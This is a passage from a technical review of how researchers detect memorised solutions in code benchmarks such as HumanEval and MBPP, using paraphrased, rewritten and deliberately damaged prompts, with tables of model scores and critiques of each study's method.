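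Scores on MBPP+ are further below the maximum. LLM Reference's *MBPP+* tracked 27 models in November 2026, with scores from 43.7% to 83.1%. The base version of ERNIE-5.5-Flash came second, although it recited only 9.2% of MBPP, a much smaller share than it recited of HumanEval. The page should be read with care, because it gives MBPP+ an average of 21.2 tests per problem and calls this 35 times the original number, and those figures can't both be right. The small model that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained on the answers scored 94.2%, but on only 226 of the problems.

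Yin and colleagues published results for small open models in May 2026. They used temperature zero and the same 378 problems for MBPP and MBPP+, so only the tests differ:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | MBPP problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 68.9% | 62.2% | 72.8% | 61.9% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 75.6% | 66.5% | 76.5% | 65.6% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.5% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 43 |
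| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.3% | 48.8% | 61.1% | 50.3% | 41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.1% | 59.1% | 62.7% | 53.4% | 35 |

The number of MBPP problems lost hardly varies, even though the models come from three developers and score from 61% to 80% on MBPP. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports similar drops of about 9 to 13 points from MBPP to MBPP+ for ten model versions. If the drop measured recall, we would expect it to differ much more between models trained on different data. The drop looks more like a property of the benchmark. Perhaps around 40 of the 378 problems have old tests so weak, or descriptions so unclear, that most models' programs pass the old tests and fail the new ones. Neither study lists the problems each model lost, so we can't check whether they are the same ones.

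### How researchers use the two benchmarks now

Most recent papers use HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as Liu and colleagues intended, to check whether programs are correct. Qin and colleagues used HumanEval+ and the original MBPP to compare ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch. Sivapiran and Uddin used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to test whether training on pairs of better and worse answers makes code more correct. They also used EvoEval, which contains altered problems, to guard against contamination.

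The testing set-up can affect scores far more than the extra tests do. Sivapiran and Uddin report that the base version of CodeLlama-7B scored 3.0% on HumanEval and 1.8% on HumanEval+, while Liu and colleagues measured 37.8% and 34.1% for CodeLlama-7B. A difference that large probably comes from how the researchers prompted the model or extracted its code from the output. Recall can't explain it, since the same model would have memorised the same solutions in both studies.

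To evaluate a new training method, Yin and colleagues trained models on APPS+, a different collection of problems, and kept HumanEval, MBPP and their augmented versions for testing. They write that this "effectively prevents data leakage", but it only prevents leakage from their own training. The Qwen, Llama and SmolLM models had already learned from large collections of web text and code, and any solutions in that data would still raise their scores on both HumanEval and HumanEval+. This matters less when comparing the same model before and after the new training, because its memory raises both scores.

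## Paraphrased prompts: the same problem in new words

A paraphrase variant describes a benchmark problem in new words and keeps its canonical solution and tests. Extra tests can't expose a correct memorised solution, partly because the prompt stays the same as the one in the training data. A paraphrase changes the prompt, so it might do better. The argument for using paraphrases has four steps:

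1. A model that relies on recall has learned to write a particular program after a particular prompt.
2. If the wording of the prompt changes, the model can no longer recall the program.
3. A model that works out its answers does equally well with either wording.
4. The drop in score from the original prompts to the reworded ones therefore measures recall.

The second and third steps are both doubtful. A model may have linked the program to the meaning of the task, or to a word such as "palindrome" that most paraphrases keep. In that case the test will miss memorised solutions. A paraphrase can also be less clear than the original, which will lower scores even if the model has memorised nothing.

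A paraphrase test that worked would be very useful, because it would need no access to the training data. Some base models from 2026 can still recite most of HumanEval, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*.

### Training on one wording and testing on another

If recall depended on exact wording, training a model on reworded problems would do little for its score on the originals. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023. They had a language model rephrase the HumanEval problems in Python, and also translated them into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama on the altered problems and tested them on the originals.

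| Training | CodeLlama 7B on the original HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B on the original HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| The original problems | 100% | 100% |
| Rephrased Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

Training on rephrased Python versions raised the number of problems the larger model solved from 59 to 133. This was 70% of the gain from training on the original problems, and it put the model ahead of GPT-4, which scored 67.0%. Training on the C versions added 12 or 13 percentage points, although a C program shares little text with a Python one.

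Some of the gain may come from practice rather than recall. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on equivalents of half of MBPP, its score on the other half also rose, by about 7 points. Yang and colleagues report no scores on a second code benchmark or on held-out problems, so we can't separate the two effects in their results. But practice is unlikely to explain all of a 45-point rise.

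The same thing happened outside programming. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 model on a Chinese translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its score on the English questions rose from 45.3% to 74.3%, even though the original model had five worked examples in its prompt and the trained one had none. What these models had learned didn't depend on the exact words.

These results are also the reason to search training data for reworded problems. *TRACER* (2026) describes a detector that turns the benchmark task and the training example into short, standardised descriptions and then compares the descriptions.

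### A model that had certainly memorised the answers

Yang and colleagues trained on new wordings and tested on the originals. A paraphrase test does the reverse by giving a new wording to a model that was trained on the original. Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Memorize or Generalize?* (March 2025), the first version of the paper later retitled *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*.

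They took the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model that had learned the answers to 226 MBPP+ problems without improving on the other 57, and tested it on three altered versions of the 226, which GPT-4o had written. One of the problems asks for the area of a rectangle. The programs in this table are the researchers' own, and the prompts are illustrations:

| Version | Prompt | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a function to find the area of a rectangle. | `l * b` |
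| Paraphrase | Create a function that works out how much space a rectangle covers. | `l * b` |
| Scrambled text | Wriet a fucntion to fnid the aera of a rectnagle. | `l * b` |
| Semantic rewrite | Write a function to find the area of a rectangle from its perimeter and one side. | `side * (perimeter / 2 - side)` |

The paraphrase and the scrambled text describe the original task, so the original program still works. The semantic rewrite reads like the original prompt but needs a different program.

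Here are the scores as training went on:

| Passes through the training data | Original | Paraphrase | Scrambled text | Semantic rewrite | The 57 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 62.8% | 47.3% | 44.2% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 36.7% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 42.9% | 47.4% |
| 60 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 84.1% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
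| 100 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 86.3% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

Before training, the model solved 139 of the original problems and 142 of the paraphrases. After 60 passes, it solved 213 and 209. It gained 74 originals and 67 paraphrases, so about 90% of the gain carried over to the new wording.

The relative accuracy drop on the paraphrases was only 0.018 after 60 passes. The gap was largest after 50 passes, at seven problems, and by 100 passes the model did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Someone who had only the original and paraphrase scores would conclude that this model hardly relied on memory, although it had memorised most of the benchmark.

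Scrambling the text worked even less well as a test. The gap between the original and scrambled prompts shrank from 14 points to 10 during training, probably because a model that has memorised a solution can identify the problem from the words that are still legible.

Only the semantic rewrites separated the trained model from the untrained one. After training on the originals, the model solved an additional third of the original problems, but the number of rewrites it solved went from 100 to 97. The gap between the two scores grew from 17 points to 51. Even here, individual failures are hard to interpret. On the rewritten rectangle problem, the trained model returned `(perimeter - 2*side) * side`, which omits the division by 2. For a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, it gives 24 instead of 12. The untrained model made the same mistake, so this error isn't evidence of recall.

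After 20 passes through the 226 problems, the model already solved 47 more of the original problems and was only two problems behind on the paraphrases. These early rows of the table don't support the idea that a weaker memory might depend more on the exact words. However, the full 60 passes are far heavier exposure than a few copies in a huge training set, and fine-tuning just before the test may differ from meeting a problem during pretraining.

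The paraphrases may also have been too close to the originals. The canonical solution to the paraphrased problem is still a function called `rectangle_area`. If the prompt gives the function's name, as MBPP's tests do, rewording the description leaves the most obvious clue to a memorised solution.

### Rewording the prompts for ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues used paraphrases again in the latest version of the paper, this time as a control. Scores had dropped sharply on their semantic rewrites, and the researchers wanted to check that GPT-5's way of writing prompts wasn't the cause. So they had GPT-5 reword the original prompts too, while keeping the task, function signature, reference solution and tests the same. They tested six Qwen-2.5 models on all 378 MBPP+ problems and on BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that use many software libraries.

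| Qwen-2.5 model | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ reworded | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.2% | 41.8% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 1.5B | 57.7% | 59.5% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| 3B | 62.4% | 63.2% | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| 7B | 68.5% | 69.1% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| 14B | 70.4% | 71.2% | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| 32B | 75.1% | 75.9% | 44.0% | 40.7% |

The mean relative accuracy drop was 0.000 on MBPP+ and 0.054 on BigCodeBench. The MBPP+ mean is zero only because the formula replaces negative values with zero. All six models did slightly better on the reworded MBPP+ problems, solving between two and seven more, and without the cut-off the mean would be about −0.019. Perhaps GPT-5's prompts were a little clearer than the crowd workers' sentences.

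For BigCodeBench, Zhang and colleagues left out the smallest model because it solved too few tasks for a ratio to mean much. Without the cut-off, the mean for the other five models would be 0.047 instead of 0.054.

This is a good control for the researchers' purpose, because it shows that a change of wording alone doesn't produce drops as large as those on the semantic rewrites, which averaged 0.118 on MBPP+ and 0.459 on BigCodeBench. But it gives very little evidence of whether Qwen had memorised MBPP, because a model that had memorised nothing would score about zero on this measure, and the deliberately contaminated model scored 0.018.

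The four larger models lost between 1.4 and 3.3 points on BigCodeBench. Rewording may have removed details that the tests check, which is more likely with instructions as long and detailed as BigCodeBench's. This is a simpler explanation than memorisation, though the models may have relied on memory a little.

### Why paraphrases of HumanEval often lower the score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found larger drops on HumanEval in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*. They had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each description, and five open models then wrote ten programs for every paraphrase.

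| Model | Original pass@1 | Average over the paraphrases | Best paraphrase of each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 68.0% | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 54.1% | 69.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% |
| CodeGen 7B | 21.8% | 19.3% | 28.2% |
| InCoder 7B | 7.9% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

Every model scored lower on average, and DeepSeek's score fell most, by nearly eight points. If the third step of the argument were right, and wording made no difference to a model that works out its answers, this would suggest that DeepSeek had memorised about 13 of the 164 problems. But the paraphrases weren't always equivalent to the originals. In Wang and colleagues' own illustration, the original asks for the numbers "from 0 to n, including n", and the paraphrase asks for the numbers "from 0 to n, separated by spaces". Python's `range(n)` stops before n, so the paraphrase drops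 the two words that would remind a careless programmer to include it. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning, but they describe no check that it did.

They also stress the last column, in which the best wording of each problem scores higher than the original, and conclude that a benchmark with only one wording per problem is unfair to models. Part of this improvement is luck. If a model solves a problem half the time, whatever the wording, and writes ten programs for each of ten wordings, the highest-scoring wording will have a success rate of about 74% on average.

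In another variant, GPT-4o revised each description to fit the function's signature and examples better. Four of the models still scored lower than on the originals, but CodeLlama's score rose from 22.0% to 41.7%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain such a large rise. CodeLlama's original score was also well below the 37.8% that Liu and colleagues measured, so something about the set-up may have lowered it.

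Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested newer and stronger models. GPT-5-mini reworded the HumanEval descriptions and deliberately made them vaguer, so that "sort" might become "arrange". The prompts for these scores keep the original function names:

| Model | Original | Reworded description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2% | 34.8% | −2.4 |
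| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | 69.5% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3% | 78.0% | −4.3 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | 54.9% | −11.0 |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6% | 68.9% | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4% | 84.1% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | 73.2% | +1.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% | 41.5% | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | 90.9% | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 96.3% | +0.6 |

(Akli and colleagues print −3.7 as the change for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, but this doesn't match the two scores beside it.)

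The average drop is about four points, with large drops for StarCoder2-15B and CodeLlama-34B. These two models may have relied more on the original wording, or they may cope worse with vague instructions; the table doesn't show which. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost three points here, while what is probably the same model lost nearly eight in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Its memory of HumanEval would be the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the paraphrases or the way of testing.

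Scores on paraphrased prompts can also change by chance. In a version that also renamed functions and parameters, about 27 of HumanEval's 164 results changed for the average model, with about 20 going from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. If 27 results changed at random, with either direction equally likely, the score would typically move by about three percentage points. A gap of that size between one set of paraphrases and the originals is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

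Akli and colleagues found that the drop in this version didn't grow with the amount of changed text, which they take as a sign that the models depend on memorised wording. But a small edit can make a task much vaguer while a long one leaves it clear, so we wouldn't necessarily expect the drop to grow with the size of the edit.

Akli and colleagues found that the same rewording, with names changed too, lowered the models' scores by 7.1 points on HumanEval but only 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems carry publication dates so that researchers can pick ones newer than a model's training data. Contamination would produce this pattern, but they favour another explanation, which is that LiveCodeBench problems state their requirements several times, in a full description, a list of constraints, a format specification and worked examples. A HumanEval description averages 231 characters.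 If a paraphrase makes one sentence vague, a model can recover the missing information from the rest of a LiveCodeBench prompt but often not from a HumanEval one. The small average change on LiveCodeBench doesn't mean that the wording had no effect there, since each model failed about 43 problems that it had previously solved and solved about 41 that it had previously failed.

### When new wording raises the score

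Akli and colleagues examined 52 of the problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only after rewording, and attributed 27% of these successes to more general terminology. They think a technical term in the original prompt had led the model to a familiar but wrong solution, and a vaguer term avoided this. If they are right, recall can lower a score on the original wording, and paraphrasing can hide recall by raising the score. The evidence is modest because they inferred the causes by reading prompts and one model's programs.

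Rewording can also help by adding information. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) used it to improve code. The study tested four models on HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, which contain harder problems built on the originals rather than paraphrases of them. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for all the strings that contain a given substring, and the harder version asks for those that contain any of several substrings. A program rewrote each description in four ways: as a negated statement, in another language, as a list of steps and as a paraphrase. Using all four together raised pass@1 by 2 to 17 points.

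More attempts alone probably don't explain this. GPT-OSS, an open model, solved 60% of HumanEval Pro at the first attempt and only 61% with five attempts at the same prompt, but 69% with the rewritten prompts. One example suggests why. The original prompt doesn't make clear whether "the sum of the first 10 octagonal numbers for each integer in the list" means one total or a list of totals. Qwen3-Coder returned a list, and also added up the wrong number of terms. The rewritten prompt removes the ambiguity by ending with the step "Return the aggregated total", and the model then passed.

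The results for paraphrasing alone are inconsistent. Akhond and Uddin write that it improved every model, but they report that GPT-4o scored 54% with paraphrased prompts, compared with 70% on HumanEval Pro and 65% on MBPP Pro with the original prompts. By these figures, paraphrasing lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 11 points.

### Changing the whole story

The one large drop that clearly came from memorisation involved much heavier rewriting. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, kept each problem's algorithm, solution and tests but put it into a new setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting in four steps:

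1. It proposed everyday settings, such as banking, healthcare or education, until there were 50.
2. It gave each input of the function a meaning in one of those settings. A string might become a user's blog post.
3. It rewrote the problem around that meaning.
4. It checked that the new description kept the original task and still matched the canonical solution. If not, the process started again.

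One HumanEval problem is to write a function that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, which the same program solves, a developer of a recommendation system needs to break social media posts into words in order to suggest connections and events.

The researchers fine-tuned two small Llama models on leaked benchmark problems and compared them with the unmodified models. On the original problems, they measured pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct. On the rewritten problems, they used a similar measure in which each attempt answers a different rewriting.

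| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 17% | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, contaminated | 82% | 13% | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 31% | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, contaminated | 88% | 24% | 64 |

Here the variants removed the whole benefit of the leaked problems, as a paraphrase test should, and the contaminated models scored slightly below the clean ones. The held-out scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fell in a similar way, so heavy training on a few hundred answers probably damages a model's general ability somewhat.

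This most likely worked where Zhang and colleagues' paraphrases failed because the new text was further from the old. On BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1, the rewritten HumanEval problems scored only 0.17 against the originals, and the MBPP ones 0.02. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because training on rephrased Python helped much more than training on C. The models also differed in size. The Llama-3.2 models used here have 1 or 3 billion parameters, against Qwen2.5-Coder's 7 billion, and a larger model might more easily recognise a problem whose story has changed.

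A heavier rewrite can make a problem harder to understand. Chen, Pusarla and Ray say that some of their prompts contained too much information and might confuse a reader. When they checked a sample by hand, 95% of the rewritten problems were consistent with the originals. Models that they had not contaminated lost between 4 and 11 points, with the largest loss for CodeLlama-13B, which fell from 48% to 37%. Some of this loss may come from contamination in the models' original training, but some must come from longer and occasionally faulty prompts.

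ChatGPT's large drop on Dong and colleagues' rewritten HumanEval is harder to interpret because they had no uncontaminated ChatGPT for comparison, whereas Chen, Pusarla and Ray could compare each contaminated model with its clean counterpart.

When nobody knows which models are contaminated, researchers have to compare models with each other. Chen, Pusarla and Ray plotted ordinary models' scores on the original problems against their scores on the rewritten ones and found a roughly straight line. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% confidence band on both HumanEval and MBPP, and they suggest that it may be contaminated. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned this same model, so some of the 61.5% it scored before their training may already have been recall. The evidence is weak, though. If the band shows uncertainty about the line's position, as such bands usually do, clean models can easily fall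 outside it because models differ in how well they handle long prompts.

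## Perturbed prompts: typos, synonyms, renamed functions and missing text

A surface perturbation changes a prompt's spelling, capitals, names, layout or individual words but leaves the task the same. Researchers have used perturbations in two ways to look for memorised solutions. Some make small changes and treat a lower score as a sign of recall. Others damage the prompt so badly that nobody could understand the task, and treat a correct answer as a sign of recall. Correct answers to unreadable prompts are much better evidence, because a score can fall for many reasons unrelated to memory.

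### ReCode and the worst-case score

The early perturbation tests for code models measured reliability. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that solves a problem still solves it when a programmer words or types the prompt a little differently. They collected more than 30 changes to descriptions, function names, code and layout. To test the changes to code and layout, they added the first half of the canonical solution to the prompt.

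This is how some of the changes would look on HumanEval's greatest common divisor problem:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Return a greatest common divisor of two integers a and b |
| Typing slips | Retirn a greatest common divisoe of two integers a and b |
| Swapped letters | Return a graetest common divisor of two itnegers a and b |
| Random capitals | ReTurn a greaTest common diVisor of two inteGers a and b |
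| Synonym | Return a greatest common factor of two integers a and b |
| Function name in another style | `greatestCommonDivisor` |
| Misspelled function name | `greatest_common_divosor` |

Wang and colleagues made five random versions of each problem for every kind of change, and counted a problem as robustly solved only if the model solved all of them. They then measured

$$\text{robust drop} = \frac{\text{originals solved} - \text{problems solved in every version}}{\text{originals solved}}$$

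$$\text{robust relative} = \frac{\text{problems lost} + \text{problems gained}}{\text{all problems}}$$

A lost problem is one the model solved from the original prompt but failed in at least one perturbed version. A gained problem is one it failed originally but solved in at least one perturbed version.

The strongest model tested, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 50 HumanEval problems from the original prompts but only 21 of them in every version of the description, a robust drop of 58%. This measure is strict, because ten kinds of change with five versions each make up to 50 prompts per problem. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each prompt would pass all 50 only 36% of the time. Results for versions of the same problem are not independent, so the effect of requiring a pass on every prompt is smaller than this, but still large.

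The robust relative score was 35%, or 58 problems, so the model gained 29 problems as well as losing 29. Memory of the original wording could explain the losses but not easily the gains, whereas a model whose answers change easily would produce both.

Some of the changes also altered the task. Five annotators compared a sample of the new prompts with the originals, and for 90% of the pairs a majority rated the meaning as exactly preserved. One published example replaces "string" with "chain", an everyday synonym that is the wrong word for Python's string type.

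In another example, MBPP's original prompt is garbled and asks whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not". The model InCoder solved this version, but it returned the opposite answer after the prompt was translated into another language and back, which produced a cleaner sentence. Memorisation of the original prompt could explain this, but so could general unreliability.

### Memorisation advantage

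Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used perturbations to look for memory. They define a model's *memorisation advantage* as the difference between its performance on data it has seen in training and on similar data it has not seen:

$$\text{ma} = \left|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\right|$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training data, *x′* is a similar prompt that the model hasn't seen, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer *y*. Memorisation advantage resembles counterfactual memorisation, but it compares one model on two texts instead of two models on one text. If *x′* is harder for some other reason, that difference is also counted as memorisation.

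Researchers don't know exactly what most models trained on, so Djiré and colleagues measured sensitivity instead. For code generation, a language model called BART reworded each prompt five times, and they ordered the results from the closest to the most distant. The code model answered each prompt three times, and they scored its answers by edit distance from the reference answer. The sensitivity is the largest fall in performance between one level of rewording and the next. These scores are invented:

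| Level of rewording | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gradual fall | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Both models lose the same amount overall, but only the one that falls suddenly has a high sensitivity. Djiré and colleagues expect a model to collapse suddenly on what it has memorised and to decline gradually on what it understands. In their example, as they damaged the text, GPT-4o abruptly lost the ability to complete a Shakespeare poem but declined slowly on a recent BBC article.

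They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks that cover writing, testing, repairing and describing code, and finding security flaws. On code generation, most sensitivities were below 0.4, and Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama had the lowest. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, far above the other models on that benchmark and above its results elsewhere.

The APPS result may well reflect memorisation, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContests, another collection of competition problems, and StarCoder's sensitivity was not unusual there. High sensitivity is therefore not a reliable sign that a model was trained on a benchmark.

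Apart from StarCoder's result on APPS, the models were generally more sensitive on MBPP than on the other code-generation benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that this is because MBPP's problems need more specific knowledge, though the models could also all have memorised the benchmark. Prompt length may also matter, since MBPP descriptions are very short and one badly chosen word can change the task. The models tested in ReCode were also more fragile on MBPP, with an average robust drop of 75% when descriptions were changed, compared with 61% on HumanEval.

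Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorisation. Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity was only 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security patches, although researchers have long suspected that models were trained on both. Djiré and colleagues take these low values as a sign of generalisation, but they also suggest that a model trained on many copies of an item might learn to tolerate noise around it. If so, low sensitivity would not distinguish heavy memorisation from generalisation.

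### Synonyms and word-replacement mutants

Replacing a single word changes a description much less than rewording all of it, so it should affect the task less. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,191 questions from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4o solved 750 of them. They then had it replace one, two or three keywords in each of those 750 with synonyms, and tested it again.

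| Keywords replaced | Solved, out of 750 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 694 | 92.5% |
| 2 | 682 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 680 | 90.7% |

Jo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on memory, but their design would show a drop even if synonyms had no effect. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had solved, so its score on the original prompts was 100% and could only fall. If it solves these questions 93% of the time on average, rerunning the unchanged prompts would also have lowered its score by about 7 points, but they report no such run. The first synonym reduced the number of solved questions by 56 and the next two together by only 14 more, as expected if most of the loss came from rerunning the questions.

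They also found that, among questions LeetCode labels medium or hard, GPT-4o did worse on the newer ones. That fits memorisation better, since older questions have had more time to spread. However, LeetCode has only three difficulty labels, and newer questions may be harder than older ones with the same label.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, use word replacement to measure how far a prompt can change before a model fails. They make many altered versions (mutants) of a task description, sort them by distance from the original, and test the model on the closest first, stopping at the first failure. They then take the distances of the last success and the first failure, which are 0.10 and 0.20 if the model succeeds at 0.05 and 0.10 but fails at 0.20. Averaging both distances over a benchmark gives the model's robustness.

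The study ranks four older models (Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B) and finds less robustness on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, in which a program does several things at once. Paul and colleagues treat this purely as a matter of robustness, I think rightly. A model that barely manages a hard task will fail after a small disturbance whether or not it has seen the task before. If these failures were evidence of recall, the models would have to have memorised mostly the complex tasks, whose long solutions are the hardest to reproduce.

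### Recall, a garbled task or ordinary sensitivity

A lower score on perturbed prompts can mean that the model needed the original wording to recall a solution. It can also mean that the new prompt is garbled or ambiguous, or that the model is sensitive to small changes of any kind. Akli and colleagues' experiment helps to separate these causes. Besides making descriptions vaguer, they added typos and formatting errors to some prompts and removed one requirement from others. Here are the average changes in pass@1 for their ten models, with examples from HumanEval problem 5, which asks for a number to go between the items of a list:

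| Change | Example | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and formatting errors | `delimter`, missing colon | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Vaguer words and new names | `place_between(items, filler)` | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | "into the input list", without saying where | −11.8 | −0.9 |

(For typos on HumanEval, Akli and colleagues print −1.5, but the ten scores in their table give −1.1.)

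Removing a requirement changes little text but withholds something the tests still check, and it lowered scores the most. Typos rarely change the task, and they barely lowered scores. We'd expect this order if most of the drop came from lost information. If a model depended on the exact text, typos should also have lowered its score noticeably.

On LiveCodeBench, which repeats its requirements, even deleting a requirement reduced success rates only slightly. Akli and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which mostly used HumanEval and MBPP, overestimated how fragile code models are. Part of the difference between the benchmarks arises because the models solved 73% of HumanEval on average but only 24% of LiveCodeBench, so they had fewer successes to lose on LiveCodeBench. The difference is still large in relative terms, as removing a requirement reduced the number of successes by 16%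 on HumanEval and 4% on LiveCodeBench.

Renaming functions is a more promising test of memory, because a name like `intersperse` could trigger recall of a particular HumanEval problem. When Akli and colleagues changed the names as well as the descriptions, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost another 9.1 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 7.3 and CodeLlama-7B lost 5.5. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost nothing and CodeLlama-34B gained 3.6. They see the losses among small models as consistent with memorisation. However, a good function name also describes what the function should do, and the renamed versions could drop the input types too, so some of the loss must come from missing information.

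Memorisation can also hide a drop in scores. Akli and colleagues note that models which remember HumanEval solutions may not need the prompt, so the measured drops are a lower bound. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) similarly warns that contamination may reduce measured sensitivity. Akli and colleagues use memorisation to explain both why scores fall and why they don't fall further. Both effects may occur, on different problems, but then the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised.

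### Prompts that nobody could understand

The reverse test removes or obscures so much of the prompt that what remains no longer specifies the task. A model that still writes the correct program must have got the task from another source.

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, compared the first 20 questions in a LeetCode dataset, which had been public for about ten years, with 20 that LeetCode published in March 2025. The five models they tested had all been released before then, so the new questions were very unlikely to be in their training data. The researchers damaged each question by adding typing errors, deleting random words or cutting off the end, with ten levels of each kind of damage from 0.1 to 1.0. A program counted as correct if it passed the two or three examples that came with the question.

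They also showed samples to four researchers with strong coding skills, none of whom thought they could understand any coding question damaged beyond 0.5.

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without damage (average of the five models) | 61% | 33% |
| Relative fall in score at level 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
| Level at which the score had halved | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Solved above level 0.7 | 122 of 900 attempts | 0 of 900 attempts |

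The models solved old questions that the human readers thought were unsolvable. All five models recognised "Given a signed 32-bit integ" as the start of a question about reversing the digits of a number. Almost every word of another question was garbled, but the models consistently wrote a program for the median of two sorted arrays. One of the few legible details was the required running time, O(log (m + n)), which is a strong hint for anyone who knows that question.

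The old questions were easier for the models, but that can't explain the last row of the table. At the highest levels of damage, the models' success rate on old questions fell to 22% of what it had been without damage. If their success rate on new questions had fallen by the same proportion, they would have solved about 65 of the 900 damaged new questions, but they solved none.

Sendyka and colleagues tested whether the models were just good at reading damaged text by writing a new question in the style of the one about medians. It describes two sorted arrays joined together and asks which of them has more elements. All five models solved the intact version. After the researchers damaged it, three wrote a program for the median and two wrote something unrelated. This is one example, though the researchers report similar results with others. The new LeetCode questions are better evidence,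 because the models had the same chance to work out the damaged text there and failed every time.

The experiment's 900 attempts on each side cover only 20 questions, the first 20 on LeetCode, which are among the best-known programming exercises. A model could recognise all of them and still have memorised little of an average MBPP problem. The human baseline is based on what four people believed they could understand, without testing whether they could solve the questions.

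How quickly scores fall is also a poor measure of memorisation by itself. Sendyka and colleagues included 20 questions from MATH, which has been public since 2021, and the score halved at level 0.19, even sooner than on the new LeetCode questions. By that measure, MATH would look unseen. They suggest this is because MATH questions are four to six times shorter, so each lost word matters more. The models still answered some MATH questions at the highest levels of damage, but an answer such as "1" or "even" is much easier to guess than a program. HumanEval and MBPP descriptions are short too, so their scores would probably also fall quickly, even for a model that had memorised them.

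In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) applied the same logic to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects. They asked models to name the file that needed changing, given only the text of a report and the name of the project. When the report mentioned no file paths, OpenAI's o3 got 70% right. It got 50% right on newer reports from the same projects and 47% on reports from other popular projects, so a lot of its success came from knowing how such projects are organised. The extra 20 points or so may come from memorisation, though reviewers selected the Verified reports and may have favoured clear ones. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which human experts reveal a report piece by piece and check whether the model mentions details they haven't yet revealed.

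### Why a correct answer is better evidence than a wrong one

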